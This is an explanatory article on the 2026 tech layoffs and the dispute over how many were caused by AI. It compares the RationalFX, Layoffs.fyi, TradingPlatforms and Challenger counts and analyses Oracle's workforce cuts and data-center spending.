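# Did AI cause the tech layoffs of early 2026? The scapegoat debate

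## The tech layoffs of early 2026 and the dispute over their cause

RationalFX, a currency-exchange company, compiled layoff notices and press reports and counted 78,557 job cuts at technology companies worldwide in the first three months of 2026, according to the release that ITEdgeNews (2026) published. About three quarters of the cuts, 59,510, were in the United States. The software company Oracle, the retailer and cloud provider Amazon and the payments company Block made the largest cuts. RationalFX linked 37,638 of the lost jobs, or 47.9%, to artificial intelligence. That share, usually rounded to "nearly half", became the center of an argument that ran from April into the summer. Some commentators saw the cuts as the first large job losses to AI, while others thought that companies were shrinking for older, more ordinary reasons and citing AI because it was a fashionable explanation.

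TechRadar's *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026) reported that Layoffs.fyi, a website that keeps its own tally of tech layoffs, counted 70,474 in the first quarter of 2026, up from 29,845 a year earlier. The site counted 167,674 in early 2023, when hardly any company could have handed much work to AI because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022. The tech industry can evidently cut more than twice as many jobs as it did in early 2026 with AI doing almost none of the work. The 2026 cuts may still have had different causes, since AI had improved enormously by then, but their size is poor evidence for either side.

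### The Nikkei Asia article

The RationalFX figures reached a wide public in early April through an article in Nikkei Asia (2026). People mostly remember the article for the phrase "nearly half", but it opened by suggesting that AI's true impact on employment was still to come. It also included an interview with Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant. "I don't know if they are directly related to actual productivity gains," he said of the cuts, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees* (2026). "Sometimes, you know, AI becomes the scapegoat from a financial perspective." He was referring to companies that had hired too many people or wanted to resize. Both sides of the later dispute therefore come from the same article. Retellings soon dropped the qualifications. The Tom's Hardware headline described the 37,638 jobs as "cut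 due to AI", although RationalFX had tied them to AI "directly or indirectly".

Hodjat also predicted that companies would need another six months to a year to see real productivity gains from AI, and that the transition would be painful. Counting from April, the gains would come between October 2026 and April 2027. If Hodjat was right, few of the cuts in January or February could have been based on gains companies had already made.

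The autumn evidence did not show the gains arriving early. In August, Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reported that finding and noted that some of the companies were cutting jobs anyway. In October, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo still saw no sign of AI raising productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). But the economist made an exception for the tech sector, which is a big one because the layoffs in question were in tech. Hodjat's window for the gains also runs until the spring of 2027.

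### From April to July

In January, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) used a survey of executives to argue in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* that companies were cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI might do. By the end of March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Marc Andreessen had both accused companies of using AI as an excuse for layoffs. In April, the dispute extended to a specific figure.

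- **April 8:** Tom's Hardware picks up the Nikkei figures, and other technology sites do the same that month.
- **April 23:** Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, add Meta to a list that already holds Amazon, Block, Atlassian and Dell.
- **April 29:** Cognizant, Hodjat's own employer, announces a restructuring around AI under the name Project Leap.
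- **May 2:** A Washington Post article circulates through Slashdot's *What if Tech Company Layoffs Aren't All About AI?* It suggests that AI may be costing jobs by driving up spending and not by saving labor.
- **May 9:** Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warns that one of the biggest reorganizations of work in decades may lie ahead, as DigiconAsia (2026) reports.
- **May 13:** The network equipment maker Cisco announces record revenue and about 4,000 job cuts in the same email.
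- **June:** The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which publishes a monthly count of announced US job cuts, puts tech cuts for January to May at 123,653, up 66% on the year before. AI is now the reason that employers give most often, according to Human Resources Director's *AI-driven tech job cuts hit two-year high, leaving HR leaders to adapt* (2026).
- **June 22:** Oracle files an annual report that names AI among the reasons for a smaller workforce.
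- **July:** After weak June employment figures, the Washington Examiner's *88,000 layoffs later, here's why I'm still not panicking about AI* argues that AI is "progress, not revolution". (The 88,000 is a separate count of US cuts blamed on AI, and has nothing to do with the 80,000 of the first quarter.)

The dispute continued after July. By October, employers had blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts, but Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) still reported that the labor data did not support their explanation.

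Those who see AI as a scapegoat argue that companies hired more people during the pandemic, from 2020 to 2022, than they later needed. Borrowing then became more expensive and investors began to ask for leaner companies, so layoffs would have followed with or without AI. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, that most of over 200 clients had struggled to put a figure on any financial return from AI. On this view, AI can't explain the layoffs if it isn't yet doing the work. Companies also have a motive to blame AI, because it makes them sound advanced and efficient rather than bad at planning their hiring.

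Those who thought AI was displacing workers generally did not claim that it explained everything. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, acknowledged in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen* (2026) that tariffs and interest rates were partly to blame for weak hiring, but argued that companies buy AI to replace workers. Those on this side could cite employers who said so in documents with legal weight, such as Oracle, which wrote that adopting AI had "resulted" in reductions to its workforce. They could also cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment fell among young software developers and customer service workers while it held steady or grew among older colleagues in the same occupations. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research wrote that other causes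 probably explained the start of that decline in 2022, but that a direct effect of AI was more plausible from 2024 on. They also judged the effect on total employment to be small so far.

Many people held neither view and thought companies were cutting jobs to fund AI. *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1'26 as AI Fever Spikes* (Quinn, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas as saying that employers were moving money into AI "at the expense of jobs". Evan Sohn of the workforce-data company Revelio Labs told SHRM that payroll was turning into capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips). Even Alan Cohen, the analyst who commented on the count for RationalFX, described several converging trends, including the unwinding of pandemic hiring.

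### Five meanings of "because of AI"

These camps were often answering different questions. For example, an accounting software company might lay off 20 of its 100 customer support workers, and its chief executive might blame AI in a memo. That explanation could refer to at least five different events.

The company may have run an AI assistant for a year, and it now resolves a fifth of all questions without human help. The 20 leave, and customers wait no longer than before. This is *realized replacement*, in which a job is cut because AI already does its work. For example, IBM planned to replace a couple of hundred human-resources staff who did routine tasks. Justin Ladner, SHRM's senior labor economist, found that announcement believable because it was small and specific. IBM has since tripled its entry-level hiring, according to Tom's Hardware, so replacing workers in one office doesn't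 necessarily shrink the whole company.

Or the assistant is a pilot project that still gets most answers wrong, but managers let the 20 go because they expect the next version to work. The remaining 80 have to cope until it does. This is an *anticipatory cut*, and Thomas Davenport, a management professor at Babson College, told SHRM that almost all layoffs with AI behind them are of this kind. Such cuts can fail. The payments company Klarna, long a showcase for automation, later admitted that it had relied on automation too heavily, that service had suffered, and that it had to spend on human support staff again.

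In a *budget shift*, the support team may have no AI. If the company wants to spend $3 million a year on computing power for a new AI product, and a support worker costs it $150,000 a year, cutting twenty support jobs covers the bill, whether or not AI can answer customers' questions. SHRM's article presents Cisco as part of this trend, although Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, denied that the aim was to save money and said the company was moving resources to where demand was growing. Under both descriptions, money moves from some employees to AI.

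AI can also lead to job cuts by reducing demand for the company's product. If a fifth of its small-business customers cancel their subscriptions because a general-purpose chatbot can do their bookkeeping, the company gets a fifth fewer questions and loses the same 20 jobs without adopting AI itself. This seems to have happened at Cognizant. Hodjat had told Nikkei Asia that Cognizant did not expect to lay off staff, but Project Leap followed within weeks. Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans 4,000 Job Cuts as AI Slows IT Demand* (2026) tied the cuts to weaker demand for Cognizant's services. Estimates of the number of cuts differ widely. That article gives 4,000, while Compare the Cloud's *Nearly 77,000 tech job cuts in 2026 traced directly to AI restructuring* (2026) gives about 15,000.

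Finally, the memo may be a pretext. In this case, the company hired 20 people too many in 2021, the customers never came, and it would have let the 20 go this quarter regardless of AI. Blaming AI for job cuts that a company would have made anyway is called *AI washing*. SHRM uses the term more loosely to mean overstating AI's part in a layoff, which would make many anticipatory cuts AI washing too.

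The memo and the *stated reason* (the cause an employer gives for a layoff) are the same in all five cases. Trackers record stated reasons without testing them, so each case would add 20 jobs to a count of cuts due to AI.

### The counterfactual test

To say that AI caused a layoff is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. If a company laid off 20 people in a quarter but would have kept them all without AI, then AI caused all 20 layoffs. If the company would have cut 12 of them anyway, AI caused eight.

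For the pretext, the answer is zero, because all 20 workers would have lost their jobs without AI too. In the other four cases, all 20 would have stayed, yet in three of those the company's AI has not taken over any worker's job. Much of the spring's argument went wrong over this difference, because people can agree on every fact about a layoff and still give opposite answers if they use different tests. Gownder told SHRM that a company which cuts staff without a mature AI agent to do the work is "not laying off people because of AI". That is true if only realized replacement counts, but false by the counterfactual test, since without AI companies would have had no expectations of it to act on and no AI computing bills to pay.

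The choice of meaning matters most for whether the jobs will come back. They are unlikely to if AI now does the work, but some may, as they did at Klarna, if managers only hoped that it would. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study by the advisory firm Gartner in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, and the reductions showed no correlation with a higher return. One would expect some correlation if companies usually cut jobs because AI had already replaced the work, so the finding counts against that explanation. It doesn't distinguish cuts made in anticipation of AI from budget shifts or pretexts.

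"Without AI" is also ambiguous. It could mean one support team without its AI assistant, or a world without the AI boom. Cisco sells equipment for AI data centers, so without the boom it would have had less to spend money on, but also fewer orders and perhaps more layoffs.

Most layoffs probably have more than one cause. Suppose the support team has had 20 more people than it needs since 2021. When the $3 million AI computing bill arrives, the finance chief looks for savings and cuts those 20 jobs because the team is overstaffed. Without AI, nobody would have looked for savings, and without the overhiring, the cut would have fallen on another team. All 20 people would have kept their jobs if either cause had been absent, so the test attributes 20 job losses to AI and 20 to overhiring, a total of 40 when only 20 people were laid off.

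Testing one cause at a time can also understate the effect of each. The assistant might do the work of 20 people in the same month that interest on the company's loans rises enough to force 20 cuts on its own. The company would still cut the 20 jobs if either cause were removed, so the test attributes no job losses to either. A statement like "half of the cuts were due to AI" therefore doesn't mean that overhiring and interest rates account for only the other half, and evidence that overhiring mattered at some company is not by itself evidence that AI didn't.

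Oracle's annual report similarly lists AI alongside management and product changes, performance issues, strategic shifts and acquisitions, without indicating how much each contributed (TechSpot, 2026). Laid-off workers are not much better placed to judge. In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell (2026) report that 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation when Gallup asked them in early 2026 for the main reason they had lost their jobs. The sample covers all industries, and many of its members had lost their jobs before the wave of early 2026. James and Pendell also caution that many workers answered "restructuring" or "cost-cutting", and that AI may have shaped those decisions without anyone telling them. The 20 support workers in the imaginary company, for example, would have heard about the savings but perhaps never about the computing bill.

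## How the figure of 80,000 cuts, half due to AI, was counted

RationalFX was even further from these decisions than the laid-off workers. It compiled its figures from lists of layoffs that others had published. Most of the method is addition, but somebody had to decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. The "nearly half" figure depends almost entirely on that decision and on the size of one company's cuts.

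### How RationalFX arrived at 78,557

RationalFX updated its count several times in early 2026. The February edition, reprinted in African Eye Report's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026), included a short methodology. RationalFX relied mainly on TrueUp, a tech job site that also tracks layoffs, then searched the news site TechCrunch, Layoffs.fyi and several state databases of WARN notices, the advance notices of large layoffs that US law requires employers to file. It added up the cuts at each company, assigned each company to the country of its headquarters, and ranked the companies and countries by size.

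The total is therefore not very independent of TrueUp's. For 2025, TrueUp counted 245,953 laid-off workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026), and RationalFX counted 244,851, less than half a percent fewer.

Sorting by headquarters also changes what the national figures mean. The 59,510 cuts that RationalFX listed under the United States are cuts by American companies, wherever the workers lived. An Oracle employee who lost a job in India would count as an American layoff. (RationalFX gave the American share as 76.7%, and TweakTown and The Standard CIO (2026) both repeated it, but 59,510 is 75.8% of 78,557.)

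RationalFX uses both "tech" and "layoff" loosely. Its lists include the online grocer Ocado, the lighting and chip manufacturer ams OSRAM, and the home design platform Livspace. In a mid-2025 edition, carried in Electronics Media's *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (2025), RationalFX took the 108,900 employees the chipmaker Intel had at the end of 2024, subtracted the 75,000 it planned to have a year later, and recorded the difference of 33,900 as layoffs. This method counts people who resign or retire without being replaced as laid off, even before they leave. IT Edge News' *Amazon accounts for over half of 2026's global tech layoffs* (2026) shows that by February 2026 RationalFX was attributing the same 33,900 cuts to Nvidia. The error doesn't affect the 2026 total, but it suggests that RationalFX didn't check its figures carefully.

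Some layoffs seem to be missing from RationalFX's count. About a week before the end of March, TrueUp already listed 59,121 laid-off workers, and Oracle's large round had not yet happened. RationalFX's total for the whole quarter is only 53,303 without Oracle. Dell may explain the gap, since it had cut 11,000 employees by early April, according to Quinn. That would have put it third in RationalFX's ranking, ahead of Block, which is currently third with 4,000. Including Dell would have lowered the AI-linked share from 48% to 42%, or raised it to 54% if RationalFX had linked Dell's cuts to AI.

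### Who RationalFX is

Press reports usually introduced RationalFX as a financial firm. Network World, quoted in Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*, called it a "U.K.-based financial services company". A company matching that description, the London currency broker Rational Foreign Exchange Limited, entered special administration, an insolvency procedure, on November 29, 2023, according to *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration* (2023), a notice from the FCA, the British financial regulator. City A.M.'s *Funds not protected as Canary Wharf firm RationalFX goes under* reported the collapse using the name RationalFX. The broker was still in administration in July 2025, when a judge ruled on its affairs in the High Court's *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re* (2025).

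RationalFX publishes its layoff reports at the web address that *Rajesh Agrawal*, an old profile of the broker's co-founder, gives for the original business. By March 2026, TechTrends' *Tech Companies Laying Off Employees in 2026* (2026) described RationalFX as a "personal finance and trading education platform". RationalFX lets anyone reuse its data in exchange for a link, so every article about the layoffs can bring the site visitors. This gives it a reason to prefer striking numbers, but isn't evidence that anyone adjusted them. RationalFX also put its list of companies in a public spreadsheet, which is more than many publishers of such figures do.

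### Who decided which cuts were due to AI

The February methodology explains how RationalFX assigned layoffs to companies and countries but contains no rule for assigning them to AI. In April, RationalFX described the 37,638 cuts as ones that could be "attributed directly or indirectly to AI implementation and workflow automation", in the version that IT Edge News (2026) published. It did not define "indirectly". Presumably its staff read the announcements and press coverage and judged each company.

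RationalFX seems to have labeled whole rounds of layoffs at a time. It called Oracle's cuts "entirely AI-driven" and tied all of Australia's 4,450 cuts to AI. It had done the same with the figures for 2025. African Eye Report's *2025's AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026) shows that RationalFX counted all 12,000 cuts at the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services as AI-related, although its own mid-2025 report had noted that the company's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, did not attribute them to AI alone.

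The word "indirectly" can cover nearly any company that spends money on AI. The online marketplace eBay was on the AI list in March with 800 cuts. TradingPlatforms, another firm that compiles layoff figures, described the same cuts as a restructuring after eBay bought the fashion marketplace Depop for $1.2 billion, with spending moving toward priorities that included AI tools. AI's role here was at most a shift in budget, and many of the cuts may have been an ordinary result of the merger. The same total includes 4,000 cuts at Block, which its chief executive attributed to what AI tools can now do.

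RationalFX was not consistent about it, either. Besides Oracle, its March and April editions name ten companies with AI-linked cuts:

| Company | AI-linked cuts |
|---|---:|
| Block | 4,000 |
| WiseTech Global | 2,000 |
| Atlassian | 1,600 |
| Livspace | 1,000 |
| eBay | 800 |
| Pinterest | 675 |
| Telstra | 650 |
| ANGI Homeservices | 350 |
| Envato | 200 |
| MercadoLibre | 119 |
| **Total** | **11,394** |

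Excluding Oracle's cuts leaves 12,384 of April's AI-linked cuts. If RationalFX kept its March labels, these ten companies account for all but 990 of them, so the 2,200 cuts at Meta could not all have been counted as AI-linked. Yet Meta was shrinking its workforce while putting over $100 billion into AI infrastructure, much as Oracle was. In January, RationalFX had cited Meta's planned cuts as a continuation of the AI trend.

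### How much depends on Oracle

The AI-linked share rose quickly. In February, RationalFX had confirmed 1,430 AI-related cuts out of 30,700, or about 5%. In early March, *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) reported 9,238 out of 45,363, or 20%. By the start of April, the share was 48%.

Block and WiseTech account for most of the first jump, and Oracle accounts for most of the second. Oracle's count rose from 254 cuts in the March list to 25,254 in April, an increase of exactly 25,000. That increase entered the data around the end of March and makes up 88% of the AI-linked cuts RationalFX added between the two editions. A number that round is almost certainly an estimate. African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026) later called Oracle's total "estimated", and Quinn, writing in the week of the cuts, reported only that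 Oracle had notified thousands of workers.

Since RationalFX classed all of Oracle's cuts as AI-driven, any change to the estimate changes both the AI-linked cuts and the overall total:

| Oracle's cuts | AI-linked cuts | All tech cuts | AI-linked share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left out | 12,384 | 53,303 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 22,384 | 63,303 | 35% |
| 25,254 (RationalFX) | 37,638 | 78,557 | 48% |
| 30,000 | 42,384 | 83,303 | 51% |

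The share of tech layoffs attributed to AI was nearly half with Oracle included and 23% without it. RationalFX acknowledged that the higher figure was "heavily skewed by Oracle", which alone made up 67% of the AI-linked cuts. Oracle's workers did lose their jobs, so they belong in the count, but someone who hears "nearly half" will probably imagine AI-linked cuts across the industry.

Oracle's cuts also distorted RationalFX's forecast of 318,592 tech layoffs for 2026. That figure is the daily average of the first 90 days multiplied by 365, which assumes that cuts as large as Oracle's would recur every quarter. At that pace, there would have been about 258,000 layoffs by October 23, but *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) put the number of affected workers at 196,000 on that date.

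### Amazon and the July count

Amazon's 16,000 cuts were the second largest in the April data, but the AI list had room left for only 990 of them. Alan Cohen, RationalFX's analyst, had explained the cuts differently to ITWeb (2026), saying that tech giants had expanded too much during the pandemic and built up layers of management, which Amazon was now trimming.

That may well be right, but RationalFX had classed all 14,000 cuts in Amazon's previous round, three months earlier in October 2025, as AI-related. If it had classed the January round the same way, the AI-linked share in April would have been 68%, with no change in the number of layoffs at any company. The share would have been 16% if RationalFX had instead left Amazon's classification as it was and attributed Oracle's layoffs to ordinary cost-cutting.

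By July, Amazon was on a list of layoffs linked to AI, with 17,094 cuts. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) reproduces the list, which came from TradingPlatforms, not RationalFX. TradingPlatforms, which HR Dive (2026) describes as a British "broker connection firm", linked 90,065 of 160,377 layoffs to AI, or 56%.

This does not independently confirm the April figure, because TradingPlatforms relies on the same trackers as RationalFX. In April it reported the same 25,254 cuts at Oracle and made the same prediction that companies would quietly rehire for many of the jobs abroad at lower pay. IT Edge News' *Cloud and SaaS companies account for 28,000 of April's 80,000 tech layoffs* (2026) gives TradingPlatforms' count at that point as 38,088 AI-linked cuts out of 80,117. Subtracting Oracle's cuts leaves 12,834, too few to include all of Amazon's. In late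 June, TradingPlatforms had only 16,600 cuts at Amazon for any reason. To reach 17,094 AI-linked cuts there a month later, it must almost certainly have moved the January layoffs onto the AI list after April.

The July headline of "more than half" depended on moving the Amazon cuts onto the AI list. If they had been counted only in the total, the AI share would have been 45.5%. The July figure is also nearly as concentrated in a few companies as the April one, since Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta account for three quarters of the AI-linked cuts. TradingPlatforms used the higher estimate for Cognizant, 15,000.

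In August, IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) reported 91,215 AI-linked cuts out of 163,427, almost the same share as in July.

TradingPlatforms thought its figures mostly counted cuts made in anticipation of AI, and did not believe that AI was doing the work of 90,000 people. Its analyst Stanislava Savisheva said that many of the layoffs came from strategic business decisions and were not a direct result of AI replacing workers. A colleague told HR Dive that most companies still had no AI systems able to replace workers completely, and that the cuts looked like "pre-emptive cost cutting measures". In April, Cohen had similarly described the automated systems as often "still far from ready" to take over from people.

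### Layoffs.fyi and its definition of an AI layoff

Layoffs.fyi counted 70,474 layoffs in the first quarter, about 10% fewer than RationalFX. Its gap with TradingPlatforms was wider by the summer. People Matters (2026) gives the Layoffs.fyi total as around 120,000 in early July, while Dayanand (2026), in *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring*, reports 153,965 from TradingPlatforms as of July 2. TradingPlatforms searches Layoffs.fyi along with other sources and can add layoffs it missed, so a higher total is to be expected. Combining several lists also makes it easier to count the same layoff twice, for instance when a press report gives a company's worldwide total and a WARN notice covers some of the same people in one state. Neither firm's published figures show how much of the difference comes from added layoffs and how much from double counting.

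Unlike RationalFX, Layoffs.fyi has a written definition of an AI layoff. Its founder, Roger Lee, explains in *AI Layoffs Tracker* that he includes every layoff that "the company or press attributed to AI", whether because the company wants to fund AI investment, is replacing people with AI, or has had its market disrupted by AI. This definition is very broad, but readers can see what it covers. Its weakness is that a company that never mentions AI can still be listed because a journalist attributed its layoffs to AI.

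### What the Challenger report counts

The monthly Challenger report is older than the tech trackers and more widely used by economists and investors. Unlike the trackers, it covers all industries, but only employers based in the United States. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, notes that the report draws on data from state labor departments and warns that it doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones. The AI figure is the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI.

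For the first quarter of 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) gives 217,362 announced cuts, of which 52,050 were in technology. Employers cited AI for 15,341 cuts in March, 25% of that month's total and more than for any other reason. For the whole quarter the number was 27,645, or 13%. (Quinn gives 12,304, or 8%, for the year so far, but that figure covers only January and February.)

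The main counts for the quarter compare as follows.

| Count | Employers covered | Total cuts | What makes a cut AI-linked |
|---|---|---:|---|
| RationalFX | Tech companies worldwide | 78,557 | RationalFX's judgment, without a published rule |
| Layoffs.fyi | Tech companies worldwide | 70,474 | The company or the press attributes it to AI |
| Challenger, all industries | US-based employers | 217,362 | The employer gives AI as the reason |
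| Challenger, technology only | US-based employers | 52,050 | The employer gives AI as the reason |

Challenger's 13% is a share of cuts in every industry, including hospitals and trucking companies, so comparing it with RationalFX's 48% doesn't show that RationalFX exaggerated nearly fourfold. If all 27,645 AI cuts had been in technology, they would have made up 53% of the tech cuts. Some were in other industries, so the true share was lower, but the quarterly totals alone aren't enough to tell whether it was 20% or 45%.

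The number of AI-linked cuts is more informative than the share, because RationalFX found 10,000 more of them in one industry than Challenger found in the entire American economy. RationalFX includes foreign companies, but WiseTech, Atlassian and the other foreign firms on its list are far too small to explain the gap. The 25,000 cuts at Oracle could explain it. Challenger can't have included them all in March, when it recorded only 18,720 tech cuts across all companies. It may have recorded some of them in April, when tech cuts rose to 33,361. RationalFX's cutoff, at the very start of April, fell just after the Oracle news.

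Industry labels also differ between counts. Challenger has a separate category for financial technology, which would naturally include a payments company like Block. The same announcement can therefore appear in two counts but be classed as "tech layoffs" in only one.

### The AI count from April to November

AI-attributed cuts in the Challenger report rose steeply while people were arguing about the first quarter. They reached 21,490 in April, according to CME Group's summary for that month, and 38,579 in May. In April, Andy Challenger again described budget shifts, saying that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles."

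Employers cited AI for about 34,000 cuts from June to October combined, fewer than in May alone, and for only about 1,300 in October. The count rose to 20,992 in November, which Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) linked partly to consumer goods companies and insurers. Such swings are hard to reconcile with AI steadily taking over more work each month. One would expect them in a count of announcements, where a few large employers can greatly raise or lower a month's total.

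From January to November, American employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI, which was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the Challenger figures. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510. Much of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. Tech cuts rose by 16% to 178,450. Employers thus blamed AI for many more cuts while announcing fewer layoffs overall.

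The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Challenger's total since it began tracking AI in 2023 was 214,218 by the end of November, which means about 193,000 by the end of October. The two counts are within 8% of each other, so it is unlikely that either badly miscounted what companies said, but this doesn't show whether the companies were right.

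By November, most of the cuts attributed to AI were no longer in tech. Tech companies announced 6,949 cuts that month for all reasons, so at least 14,000 of the AI-attributed cuts must have come from other industries. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying, "What is different is who is citing it." The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A plan like that can enter the count in the month it is announced, even though the affected workers may keep their jobs for years.

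## Oracle: cutting staff while paying for data centers

Oracle accounts for two thirds of the cuts that RationalFX linked to AI. It sells databases and business software, and it rents out computing power from its data centers, increasingly to AI companies such as OpenAI. On March 31, 2026, at about six in the morning, employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received an email from "Oracle Leadership" telling them it was their last working day. The Next Web (2026) reported that neither their managers nor human resources had warned them, and that Oracle had not confirmed how many people it was laying off.

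### How many jobs Oracle cut

Figures for the job cuts ranging from 10,000 to 30,000 circulated within days. The upper end comes from the investment bank TD Cowen, which estimated that Oracle would cut 20,000 to 30,000 employees, or roughly 18% of its staff. Oracle had 162,000 employees, so 18% would be about 29,000, which fits only the top of that range. Canadian HR Reporter's *Oracle cuts up to 30,000 jobs worldwide* used the top figure in its headline, while TechSpot's *Oracle layoffs could reach 30,000* (2026) attributed the range only to "some estimates". The lower figures come from early press reports. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) had "10,000+" in its headline, and Business Today's *Today is your last working day* (2026) put the number at around 12,000, with more cuts to come.

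RationalFX's figure of 25,254 probably also came from TD Cowen's estimate, because the 25,000 cuts RationalFX added around the end of March are exactly the midpoint of the bank's range. If so, RationalFX counted a forecast as actual layoffs.

The first firm number came in June from Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, which gives a workforce of about 141,000 on May 31, 2026. A year earlier it had been about 162,000, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) treated the difference as the number of people laid off, but it is a net figure. The workforce would shrink by 21,000 if Oracle laid off 25,000 people and hired 4,000, or if it laid off 15,000 and didn't replace 6,000 who resigned.

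The 21,000 also covers a whole year, and Oracle was already cutting jobs in the summer of 2025. It reported $402 million in restructuring costs, mostly severance pay, for June to August 2025, up from $73 million in the same months of 2024. That is 23% of the $1.78 billion it spent on restructuring over the full year. If each job cost the same to cut, about 4,700 of the 21,000 had gone by the end of August, leaving about 16,000 for the following nine months.

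The remaining $1.4 billion of restructuring costs is a rough check on the other figures. It would come to nearly $140,000 each for 10,000 people, which seems too generous when employees in India were among the worst hit, or about $55,000 each for 25,000, which is plausible. The lowest figures therefore look too low, while RationalFX's remains possible. But if Oracle cut 25,254 jobs in one quarter and shrank by only 21,000 in a year, it must have hired thousands more people than resigned. A better guess is roughly 16,000 to 20,000 job cuts. With 16,000, the AI-linked share in RationalFX's count would be 41% instead of 48%.

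### What Oracle told staff, investors and regulators

In the email, Oracle told employees that it had eliminated their roles "as part of a broader organizational change" after considering its "current business needs". The passages that news outlets quoted don't mention AI.

Three weeks earlier, Oracle had told investors something different. In its March 10 quarterly results, Oracle (2026) wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that it was reorganizing its product development teams into smaller groups. It added that the technology let it "build more software in less time with fewer people". Oracle was claiming that AI was already replacing workers, at least programmers. Gizmodo's *Oracle will downsize its product teams because of AI* was skeptical, calling this kind of explanation customary in Silicon Valley and noting that Oracle's share price had fallen by more than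 half since September. In June, Oracle (2026) partly credited "operating efficiency actions" for its record operating income but did not tie those actions to AI.

Oracle also had to keep regulators informed. In a March filing it put the cost of its restructuring plan at up to $2.1 billion, mostly for severance, as FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* reported. The annual report then explained the plan in three places, and the explanations don't quite match:

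- In the section on risks, Oracle wrote that adopting AI had "resulted" in a smaller workforce.
- In the notes to its accounts, it wrote that the plan was meant to improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies". Its description of the previous plan, from fiscal 2024, cited acquisitions and didn't mention AI.
- In management's discussion of the results, it attributed most of the plan's measures to its continued emphasis on cloud products, a strategy older than the AI boom.

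Oracle told both investors and regulators that AI was a reason for the job cuts, but never that it was the only one. These statements are some evidence of AI's role, because US law prohibits companies from misleading investors about anything important. But they commit Oracle to very little because none of them includes a number, and the sentence in the risk section would be true even if AI had replaced only fifty people.

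Oracle never told any of these audiences that it was cutting jobs to pay for data centers. It came closest in the annual report, where it wrote that investments, including in cloud infrastructure, had offset some of the plan's savings. Analysts and journalists inferred from Oracle's finances that it was shifting money from staff to data centers. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026), for example, described the cash as "redirected" into data centers.

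### How the budget shift works

Oracle laid off thousands of people in a year when its net income rose by 37%. (The analyst quoted by IT Edge News cited a 95% jump, which probably refers to the quarter that ended in November 2025, when Oracle reported a 91% rise in earnings per share.) The layoffs are less surprising when one compares Oracle's profit with its cash.

| Billions of dollars, fiscal years ending in May | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
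|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Net income | 10.5 | 12.4 | 17.1 |
| Cash from operations | 18.7 | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 6.9 | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| Free cash flow | 11.8 | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| Restructuring costs | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate, minus its capital expenditure. It can be deeply negative at a profitable company because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use. Oracle spent $55.7 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in fiscal 2026, but it deducted only $7.6 billion of depreciation from that year's profit. Its net income also included a one-time pretax gain of $2.7 billion from selling its stake in the chip designer Ampere.

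Oracle filled the gap mainly by borrowing. Its debt rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion in a year, and it raised another $5 billion by selling preferred stock. It has also signed $260 billion of leases, nearly all for data centers, that had not begun by the end of May. They will run for 15 to 19 years and cost an average of $14 billion to $17 billion a year.

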